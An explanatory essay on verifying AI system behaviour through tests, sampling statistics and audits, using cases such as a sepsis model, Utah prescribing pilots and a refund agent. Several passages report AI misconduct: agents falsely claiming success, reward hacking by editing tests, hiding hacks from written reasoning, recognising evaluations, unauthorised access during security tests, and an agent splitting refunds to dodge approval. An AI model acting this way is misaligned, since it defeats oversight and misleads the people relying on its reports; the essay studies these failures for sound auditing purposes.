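A claim about what a system does counts as verified behaviour when someone has tested it on cases that represent the system's real use and reported the uncertainty. A supplier that advertises "95 per cent accuracy" may not have said what the tool is accurate at, whose cases it was tested on, or how far off the figure could be.

### From a claim to a result

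Suppose the consumer lender wants to verify that its loan tool does not turn away good customers. It cannot test this directly, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. It can instead use the earlier criterion, that underwriters who re-read refusals overturn no more than 5 per cent. But this measures disagreement with underwriters, so the tool will pass if it and the underwriters are both too strict. When the lender reports the result, it should mention that it measured disagreement with underwriters and not whether refused applicants would have repaid.

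The tester then chooses the cases. A random sample of recent files is best for estimating how often the tool fails, but it will contain few of the rare cases that may matter most. If one applicant in 200 has foreign income, a sample of 200 will contain about one of them. The tester can add a second set of rare and difficult files, but should report its results separately, because a combined failure rate would not reflect the lender's actual mix of cases.

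Pairs of cases that differ in only one respect can show whether that difference affects the result. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas and made eight versions of each, changing names and pronouns to suggest four races and two genders. They asked eight language models, all now old, to rate the applicants. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. Qualifications cannot explain these gaps, because they were the same in every version. The researchers also compared the real applicants' ratings by group, but that comparison could not rule out differences in qualifications.

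Gaebler and colleagues point out that this method can miss some bias. A tool that deleted names and pronouns before scoring would pass, even if it marked people down for something closely linked to gender, such as having attended a women's college.

The tester should decide what counts as a failure before seeing any results. Upwork, a freelance marketplace, tested AI agents on 322 jobs that people had already completed to the client's satisfaction. Expert freelancers wrote between 5 and 20 acceptance criteria for each job and labelled each one critical, important, optional or "pitfall", according to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*. The lender could do something similar on a smaller scale. Refusing a sound application might be a critical failure, while sending one to an underwriter unnecessarily might be a minor one, since it delays the applicant by only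 a day.

Tests should run on the system as deployed, because the software around a model can greatly affect its performance. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software that connected it to the test. Both scores may be correct, because they describe two different systems built on the same model.

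Faults in the test can also look like faults in the system. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked GPT-6 Astra to run a small experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer, and it reported these failures as a key finding about the models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives this as an example of poor AI research, but human testers can make the same mistake. Reading a few dozen outputs before adding up the scores would usually catch it.

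Finally, the tester reports the result with a confidence interval. If underwriters overturn 8 of 200 refusals, the measured rate is 4 per cent, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 2 to 8 per cent. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95 per cent of samples.) The lender's claim of "no more than 5 per cent" could well be true, but this sample doesn't establish it. If the measured rate stayed at 4 per cent, underwriters would have to re-read about 2,000 files before the top of the interval fell below 5 per cent. A lender that can't review that many files could make a more modest claim, such as "no more than 8 per cent", as long as it did so before the test.

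### What changes with language models and agents

A language model may give different answers to the same question, as it did in Yorke's repeated runs on parliamentary questions. Running each case once gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate, but repeated runs are needed to show which applicants would have got a different answer on another day. Repetition cannot make up for a narrow choice of cases, because running 100 applications five times gives 500 results about only 100 applications.

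Agents are harder to test because their tasks can involve many steps. To refund a customer, an agent might read the message, find the order, check the policy, make the payment and send an email. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, a 20-step task will succeed only 82 per cent of the time (0.99^20). A real agent may do better, because it can notice and correct a mistake, or worse, because an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. The tester therefore needs to test the whole task, since multiplying the success rates of the steps could give a badly wrong estimate.

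An agent's own account of what it did is poor evidence of success. The *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* from Zapier, which sells software for connecting applications, reports that agents wrongly declared success in 72 to 91 per cent of the tasks they failed, depending on the model. Newer models may be more reliable, but Zapier's remedy is sensible for any model. It checks the final state of the applications and passes a task only if every check succeeds.

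For a refund, the tester would check that the right amount reached the right account, and that the agent had not paid it twice or changed anything else. To avoid moving real money, the tester needs a copy of the lender's systems with dummy accounts. The copy should be as realistic as possible, because an agent that works well with 50 tidy dummy accounts may struggle with 50,000 untidy real ones.

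People cannot read tens of thousands of outputs, so testers often use another language model to score them. To check this scorer, people label some of the same outputs without seeing its scores. The tester then works out what share of the real failures the scorer caught and what share of the good outputs it wrongly failed. Overall agreement is a poor measure because, if 2 per cent of outputs are bad, a scorer that passes everything will match the human labels 98 per cent of the time.

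Suppose a scorer catches 80 per cent of failures and wrongly fails 5 per cent of good outputs. If the true failure rate is 2 per cent, the scorer will report 6.5 per cent (0.02 × 80 + 0.98 × 5), most of it false alarms. The tester can correct for this:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (6.5 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 2 per cent. But the correction is reliable only if both rates are accurate. A random sample of 200 outputs would contain about four real failures, far too few to estimate the catch rate. The tester should add more known failures, preferably from real complaints, because invented errors may be easier to spot.

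Scorers can also be biased. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so it is unwise to let a model mark its own answers or those of a closely related model. The organisers of a testing programme in Singapore concluded in 2025 that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting the results, according to EDB, the country's economic development agency. Models have improved a lot since then, but someone still has to produce the labels used to check whether the scorer is accurate.

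### What a run without failures shows

A test in which nothing goes wrong does not show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of cases, and that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that it gets through one case without failing is 1 − *p*, so the chance that it gets through *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

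(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true rate were above this bound, a clean run would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. For all but small samples, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Cases, none failed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
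| 25 | 11.3% | 12% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The first row applies to the auditor who drew 25 of the lender's approvals of new AI uses. If all 25 had been in order, the approval process could still have been failing about 11 per cent of the time. The limit would have been slightly lower for the 60 approvals already on the register, because the sample covered a large part of them. At most five, or 8 per cent, could plausibly have been invalid.

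In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets AI from a company called Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. The AI then prescribes by itself up to the 500th patient, and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample.

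If physicians found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 3 per cent after 100 patients and 0.6 per cent after 500. At a rate of 0.6 per cent, 60 of the next 10,000 patients would receive a wrong prescription. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the second stage as covering 500 patients. If those exclude the first 100, the bound would fall to 0.5 per cent.

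Whether that is acceptable depends on what counts as an error. Nolla states that clinicians have agreed with more than 96 per cent of the AI's recommendations in real cases. If the disagreement rate were 4 per cent, the chance of no disagreements in 100 patients would be less than 2 per cent. So if the first stage recorded no errors, the physicians were probably counting only more serious ones.

The pilot also limits the harm an error can do. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that the AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance, and that it cannot prescribe oral medication or treat severe acne. These controls matter because 500 patients are too few to reveal very rare errors. Showing that the error rate is at most one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients without an error.

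*The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes an earlier Utah pilot in which another company's AI renews existing prescriptions. Physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and about 10 per cent at random after that. If they found no failures in the first 250, that would bound the failure rate for that class at 1.2 per cent. Checking 250 renewals in each class is much better than checking 250 in total, because an AI that handles one class of drug well may handle another badly.

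### How the assumptions fail

The arithmetic is exact, but it depends on assumptions that real tests often break. One such assumption is that the cases are independent. If a tester makes 500 loan applications by changing the names and dates on 50 originals, the tool may treat the ten copies of each original alike. The test then has only 50 independent cases, and the bound rises from 0.6 to 5.8 per cent.

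The test cases must also resemble later use. The first adults to sign up for an acne app may be younger, or better at taking clear photographs, than those who join after an advertising campaign. An average can hide a group with much worse results. If only 20 of the first 100 patients had dark skin, no failures among the 100 would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 14 per cent for those 20, compared with 3 per cent for the whole group.

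The bound assumes that reviewers notice every error. If physicians catch only half of them, the bound roughly doubles, to about 6 per cent after 100 patients. Physicians who see the AI's recommendation first may be inclined to accept it, and a same-day review cannot catch a bad reaction that begins two weeks later. Planting a few wrong prescriptions among the real ones, and intercepting them before they reach anyone, would give an estimate of how many errors the reviewers miss.

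The tester should fix the number of cases in advance and must report every attempt. A system that fails 3 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 100 cases without a failure. If its supplier restarts the count after each failed attempt, without improving anything, the chance of at least one clean run in ten attempts is nearly 40 per cent. A supplier that fixes the fault has a good reason to start again, but the reader still needs to know how many attempts there were.

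The bound also covers only the version that the tester examined.

### Benchmark scores and an organisation's own work

Many organisations choose a model by its benchmark scores because these are public and free. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and also gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. It grades the results against what it would expect of an employee.

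Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Both averaged 65 per cent on Epoch's own tasks in October 2026, so the index was a good guide to how the two compared. In November, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tied on the index, but Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent on the tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Someone at Epoch who had relied on the index would have had little reason to prefer either model.

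The gap is uncertain. The October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the November round was about as small, and the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95 per cent interval for the average gap would run from roughly 0 to 34 points. The models might also rank differently at a lender, whose work has little in common with Epoch's. The lender therefore has reason to test both models on its own files rather than copy Epoch's choice.

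These percentages also make the work look better than it was. A score of 65 per cent means the work met 65 per cent of the items on the grading list. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every October task if a person had submitted it. In November, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. A buyer who wants to hand over whole tasks should therefore ask how many the model completed acceptably, which may be none even when the average score is high.

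### The sepsis model and hospital testing

The best-known case of a model performing worse for a customer than its supplier reported comes from American hospitals. Epic, a large supplier of electronic patient records, offered a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

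Wong and colleagues first measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent, but they found 63 per cent. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, of which only 843 involved sepsis, so doctors would have had to respond to about eight alerts to find one patient with sepsis. The model missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, about two-thirds of the total.

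Part of the difference arose because Epic had defined sepsis using billing records, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, adopting a more standard definition and advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The 2021 figures therefore describe an old version, but Epic's advice implies that results from other hospitals may still not carry over.

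*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), a later study at Michigan, found that the Epic model ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time when the test counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62 per cent for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 per cent for those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Even a test on real patients can overstate a tool's value if it counts predictions made too late to help.

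More hospitals now report doing their own tests. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 survey and found that, of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61 per cent had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data and 44 per cent for bias. Hospitals with more money were more likely to have done so. A US government brief on the 2024 survey put the share that evaluated models for accuracy at 82 per cent and for bias at 74 per cent. This apparent progress is based on self-reports, and a hospital that had checked 50 records could give the same answer as one that had repeated the Michigan study.

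### Singapore's testing pilot

Organisations without a research team can hire outside testers. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a Singaporean government agency, launched a pilot to work out good practice for testing generative AI in real use. The pilot, which the foundation describes in *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025), paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Twelve of the applications were for internal users and five for external ones.

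Each pair had to choose which risks to test, how to measure them, what data to use and who or what would score the output. Many of the applications summarised documents, extracted data or answered questions from an organisation's own files, so the deployers worried most about answers that were inaccurate, incomplete or not robust. The AI Verify Foundation argues that much testing still focuses on the safety of the underlying models rather than the reliability of the finished applications.

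The pilot is better evidence that this kind of testing is practical than that the 17 applications worked well, because the deployers decided which risks mattered and the pairs had time to test only some of them. According to the AI Verify Foundation, a follow-up guide covers invented answers, undesirable content, data leaks and deliberate attacks. A lender that followed it would still have to design its own test for wrongful refusals.

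### An audit of a whole employment service

Some failures appear only when a tester follows people through an entire process. At Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, an analyst turns an employer's vacancy into search terms, searches for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, and draws up a shortlist. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined all seven stages, from the vacancy to the employer's decision, using about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022. Each record pairs one candidate with one vacancy.

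Overall, women were 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. For full-time jobs, however, the agency shortlisted 9.0 per cent of the women and 11.9 per cent of the men. The gap was similar for jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000, but there was almost none for part-time and low-paid jobs. The vacancies that matched women's profiles also paid an average of €1,147 a year less than those that matched men's, and a pay gap remained within 15 of 20 sectors.

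The records contained nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce. The process may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. Galdón-Clavell could not tell which, and treats this uncertainty as a finding.

The size of these gaps is uncertain because the data did not include qualifications or experience, and 24 per cent of the records lacked the candidate's gender. A candidate who matched 30 vacancies also appears 30 times. The statistical tests treat these appearances as separate cases, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

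The cause of the gaps is also unclear. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency kept no record of whether they did so, which search terms they used or why they rejected anyone. Neither the agency nor the auditor could see how the platform matched and ranked candidates.

The agency could use paired cases to answer part of this question without the supplier's help. It could add dummy profiles to the platform that were identical except for gender, and run its usual searches. If the men's profiles ranked higher, the agency would have a specific fault to raise with TalentClue. If not, it could give analysts search results in which only the names and genders differed, and see whom they shortlisted.

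## Why documents and behaviour disagree

An auditor who reads an organisation's policies and then tests its AI system will often find a gap between what the documents lead a reader to expect and what the deployed system does. If the consumer lender's policy leads its board to expect that underwriters open every low-scoring file, but according to the logs they open 94 per cent, the gap is six percentage points. A vague promise to "use AI responsibly" creates no gap, because it is compatible with any number of unopened files.

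Process and behaviour can each be sound or poor, which gives four combinations.

| | Sound behaviour | Poor behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound process** | The lender tests every update before staff use it, and underwriters overturn only 3 per cent of a fresh sample of refusals | Three suppliers each test their part of a hiring system for bias and pass, but the combined system favours men |
| **Poor process** | Staff ask an unapproved chatbot about their holiday entitlement, and its answers are correct | Staff connect an unapproved chatbot to customer files, and it shows one customer another's balance |

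An organisation's documents can be poor even when its AI behaves well, though people worry more about good documents that hide bad behaviour. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and judged that it did not support its own conclusion, although later evidence from outside the company did. Readers in February could not have known that such evidence would emerge. Similarly, the holiday chatbot may be accurate only by luck, and nobody is responsible for checking whether it stays accurate.

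### Documents written for the checker

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal rules because outsiders expect them, whether or not the rules help with the work. When the rules get in the way, organisations "decouple" them from the work. Staff carry on much as before, and managers avoid inspecting the results too closely.

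In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power observed that auditors increasingly examined an organisation's systems for controlling its work and spent less effort on the work itself. This gives the organisation a reason to produce the records the auditor will look for. Power also described "colonisation", in which an audit changes the work, but mainly by making staff concentrate on what the auditor can check.

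The anonymous accuser in the Delve affair admitted that their own company had adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate, which is close to decoupling. Most cases are probably less deliberate. For example, a manager copies a policy from a template because a customer asked for one, intends to put it into practice, and then gets too busy to do so.

An auditor can look for signs that people use a document in their ordinary work. If the lender has monthly monitoring reports, the auditor could check when staff created each one. Twelve reports that all date from the week before the audit are poor evidence of monthly monitoring. The auditor could also ask whether a document has ever caused inconvenience, because a risk assessment that once delayed a launch is more believable than 30 that changed nothing.

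This theory can make people too cynical. Injuries fell at workplaces that obtained a safety certificate, so at least some organisations do what their paperwork commits them to.

### Testing one system and using another

A supplier's documents can be accurate and still describe a different system from the one the organisation uses. The supplier may have tested last year's version, used a different cut-off score, or tested only one component of a product that contains several.

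*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) explains how documents and behaviour can disagree in hiring. One company supplies a parser that extracts information from CVs, another supplies software that ranks the candidates, and the employer chooses the cut-off score. Each part can appear unbiased when tested separately, even though the combination discriminates.

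Each step in a hiring process can meet a guideline that the process as a whole does not. American guidelines treat it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the highest group's. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs. The parser passes on 80 per cent of the men's CVs and 72 per cent of the women's. The ranking software then keeps 50 per cent of the remaining men and 45 per cent of the remaining women, and the employer's cut-off score keeps the same proportions of those who are left. The women's rate is 90 per cent of the men's at every step, so both suppliers and the employer can truthfully report that their own step meets the guideline. But 200 men and only 146 women reach an interview, so the women's overall rate is 73 per cent of the men's, which is below the 80 per cent threshold.

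The parts may also follow different definitions of fairness. A parser that ignores gender might feed a ranking tool designed to select men and women at equal rates, and neither supplier would know how the other's choice affected its own product. Sharma and Molamohammadi drew on published research and laws, so their examples show how such failures could arise but not how often they do.

They argue that, even if all the companies cooperated, none could see enough to audit the whole system. This seems too pessimistic about detecting the problem. The employer could send matched dummy applications through the whole process and count who reached an interview, without knowing how any component worked. Finding the cause is harder because each company sees only its own part. Fixing it is also harder, since the employer may be legally responsible for a fault that only a supplier can correct.

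The description of a test can also be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error had connected them to the open internet, although the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anyone relying on that description would have thought the models could not reach a real target. Trying to open an outside web page from inside the simulation would probably have revealed the error.

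Anthropic's first search for such incidents had a similar problem. It covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed a model could have reached the internet, and it found three incidents. The search missed another set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this in August 2026 while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found the fourth incident among the missed transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

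### People who cannot do what the procedure assumes

Many AI policies rely on a sentence such as "a qualified person reviews every recommendation". The review works only if that person has enough time, can spot mistakes and is willing to reject the software's recommendation.

An auditor can sometimes show that time is short without watching anybody work. Suppose the lender's procedure calls for a ten-minute review of each low-scoring file, and 1,200 such files arrive in a week. The reviews would take 200 hours, but four underwriters working 35 hours each would have only 140 hours between them, even if they did nothing else. They must be skipping files or spending less time on each one, whatever the training records suggest.

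Skill can also decline after an organisation has written its procedure. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres whose doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. They looked only at examinations done without the AI. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients.

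The AI may not explain the whole drop, because the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed too. The study also measured how well doctors worked alone, which is different from how well they check an AI's suggestions. Still, if a hospital relies on its doctors to find what the software misses, it depends on a skill that seems to have weakened within months. The hospital's documents would not show this change, because they would list the same procedure and qualifications throughout.

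It is just as hard to tell from a document whether recruiters are willing to disagree with the software. Research that Sharma and Molamohammadi reviewed found that biased recommendations change the decisions of the people who receive them. If recruiters tend to adopt the software's preferences, a policy that requires a human to make the final decision removes less of the bias than its readers would expect.

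### Changes after the audit

Even an accurate audit goes out of date, because a system's performance can change over time without anyone touching the software. This is called drift. Sometimes the cases change, as when more self-employed people start applying to the lender. The right answer can also change, since a debt that an applicant could have afforded last year may be too much for her now if interest rates have risen.

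The sepsis model that Michigan researchers tested is also an example of drift. The University of Michigan's hospital switched it off in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the model was raising spurious alerts, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021). A careful test from 2019 would have been accurate for that year but out of date by April 2020.

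Sharma and Molamohammadi suggest that a screening tool might treat groups acceptably when it handles 1,000 applications a month but not when it handles 10,000. This could happen if the employer can still interview only the same number of people, so the cut-off score rises. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width, with the women's average a tenth of a standard deviation lower. A cut-off that passes 20 per cent of men passes 17.3 per cent of women, which is 87 per cent of the men's rate. A cut-off that passes only 2 per cent of men passes 1.56 per cent of women, which is 78 per cent of the men's rate. The tool would then fall below the 80 per cent guideline, although its scoring had not changed.

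An organisation can respond to drift by naming triggers, which are events that require a new audit or test. For hiring systems, Sharma and Molamohammadi list a supplier's update, a change to job requirements or cut-off scores, and a substantial change in who applies. They also recommend an audit at least every quarter. That seems frequent for a tool that rarely changes and too infrequent for one that changes weekly, so the triggers are probably more useful than the fixed interval.

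Triggers work only if somebody hears about the change, so the lender's contract should require the supplier to announce updates in advance. Sharma and Molamohammadi also recommend recording which version, settings and cut-off score produced each decision, along with any manual override. Without these records, an auditor who finds unfair refusals in June may be unable to tell whether they began with the April update.

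Monitoring can catch changes that nobody announced. Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications a week and refused 30 per cent of them at the time of its audit. Chance alone will move the weekly figure by a point or two. If the lender sets an alert for any week more than 4.3 points (three standard deviations) above or below 30 per cent, it will get a false alarm about once every seven years. If the true refusal rate then rises by half a point a month, the alert will probably go off within six months. A lender that compared each week only with the one before could miss the change, because the rate would rise by only about a tenth of a point a week.

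But the refusal rate could stay at 30 per cent while the tool began refusing the wrong people, so the lender also needs to repeat its tests, using both the original cases and a fresh sample. If the tool does worse than before on the original cases, it has changed. If it does as well as before on those but badly on the new ones, the applicants have probably changed. This helps with a problem that Sharma and Molamohammadi raise, that employers cannot tell whether a supplier's update or a different pool of applicants has made a tool less fair. With a language model, the lender would need to run each case several times, since some answers vary even when the model has not changed.

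Controls need monitoring as well. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests) had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier. An organisation can test such a control by regularly sending a harmless request that the control should block.

### Measurement that changes behaviour

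People often change their behaviour to suit a measure, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. If the lender rewarded underwriters for rarely overturning the tool's refusals, the overturn rate would fall, but the refusals might be no better. Training can also make an AI model change its behaviour to suit a measure.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning for signs of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a program might change the test that the program is supposed to pass.

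Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. But signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 per cent more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

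If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model's vocabulary therefore seems to have changed much more than its behaviour.

In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause, although the evidence comes from small runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

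Even if developers don't penalise anything in a model's reasoning, training on its final answers may make that reasoning less revealing. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports small experiments in which researchers penalised a model only for admitting in its final answer that it had cheated, and the admissions disappeared from its reasoning too.

Most organisations never train a model, but they can make a similar mistake. Suppose a company's AI agent writes a note explaining each refund, and a manager keeps adjusting the agent's instructions until the notes stop mentioning missing approvals. The agent may now be getting the approvals, or it may just have stopped reporting that they are missing. To find out which, the manager needs to compare the notes with the payment records.

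A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which evaluators call evaluation awareness, and behave better than usual. Volkswagen's cars did something similar because the company wrote software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only while a test was running. A model may do this without being deliberately programmed to, by picking up clues from the test itself.

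In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could weaken the test results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

An agent can easily recognise a test if the customers in it are called "Test User 1" and "Test User 2". Copies of real cases, with the personal details changed, are better. Logs of real use are better still, because there is no test to recognise. METR (2026) wrote in its March review that weeks of public use without major incidents had raised its confidence in the model. That is useful evidence about failures that people would notice, but much weaker evidence about hidden ones.

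### METR's reviews of a risk report

Anthropic's August report and METR's reviews of it show that a conclusion can be right even when the published case for it is weak. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication.

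The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reason determines how long the conclusion will hold. The lender could be in the same position if its loan tool has caused few losses mainly because it handles only loans below £5,000. A report that losses are low would be correct, but it would offer little reassurance once the board let the tool handle loans of £100,000, even if every test result in it still held.

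After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So outsiders who read only the published report would have had too favourable a view of one of the company's main controls. However, the reviewers were comparing a shorter document with a fuller one and had not tested the monitoring themselves.

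In November, after Anthropic had given it extensive non-public data, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automating AI research, which a reader could not have learned from the overall rating alone.

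Better documents would not remove all the uncertainty. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. The lender has an easier task, because it can at least define wrongful refusals and count some of them.

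### A refund rule, from policy to test

Several causes can combine, as in this invented case. An online retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds, and company policy requires a supervisor to approve any refund above 200 dollars before the money is sent. An auditor wants to know whether this happens.

The auditor starts with the policy, which is clear and up to date, and expects to find no unapproved refunds above the limit. She then opens the payment software's settings and finds an approval limit of 200 dollars. If she stopped here, she would report that the control was in place, which would be correct for the day she checked.

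Next, she takes the payment log for the past three months, adds up the payments for each order, and finds 340 refunds above 200 dollars. She matches them against the supervisors' approvals and finds that 19 of them, or 5.6 per cent, had no approval.

Twelve of the 19 refunds were for orders with several items. The agent had refunded each item separately, and every payment was below the 200-dollar limit. The policy applies that limit to the whole refund, but the software applies it to each payment. Another five happened over two days in May, after a supplier's update reset the limit to its default of 500 dollars. Staff had entered the last two by hand in an older program that has no approval step.

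If she had searched the log only for single payments above 200 dollars, she would have found seven unapproved refunds out of 328, a rate of 2.1 per cent. She would have missed the 12 split refunds, which were the most common fault.

Finally, she tests the agent in a copy of the system with dummy customers. She requests 30 refunds for single items that cost more than 200 dollars, and the agent asks for approval every time. She then requests 30 refunds for pairs of items that each cost less than 200 dollars but together cost more. The agent splits 22 of these refunds into two payments without getting approval, a problem she would have missed if she had tested only single items.

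She checked every refund above the limit, so 5.6 per cent is the exact rate for those three months, but it is less reliable as a forecast. If each refund had the same independent chance of lacking approval, the 95 per cent interval for that chance would be 3.6 to 8.6 per cent. But a single faulty update caused five of the failures, so the rate could be much lower in a quarter without one, or much higher if the next faulty update goes unnoticed for a month.

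The retailer replies that it owed the customers 17 of the 19 refunds, so only two payments were wrong. It has therefore lost little money so far, but this doesn't show that the approval rule is unnecessary. The rule is there partly to stop fraud, and a customer who discovers that the agent splits refunds can use this to avoid needing a supervisor's approval.

The retailer changes the software so that the limit applies to the whole order, closes the older program and adds a check of the limit after every update. These changes are sensible, but the auditor has only a description of them so far, so she repeats the 30 paired requests and then waits for real refunds. About 300 in a row with approval would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 1 per cent. At the current volume, reaching that number would take nearly three months.

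### Whether either kind of evidence is enough

To conclude from documents alone that the lender's tool wrongly refuses few people, one must assume that the records describe what people really do, that they concern the system now in use, and that a good process produces good results.

An auditor can do a lot to support the first two by checking dates, sampling records and comparing version numbers. The third is harder to support. It is plausible as a tendency, and the studies of older certificates give some evidence for it, but the lender can't use it to work out how often its own tool is wrong. Documents can be enough to support claims about the process, such as that a named manager has the authority to reverse a refusal.

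Relying on tests alone requires different assumptions. The test cases must resemble real use, and there must be enough of them to reveal the failures that matter. The system must behave the same way when nobody is testing it, and it must not change before the next test.

Logs of real use largely meet the first and third of these. Testing remains weak on rare failures and future updates, so the lender still needs evidence about its payment limits and its rules for new versions.

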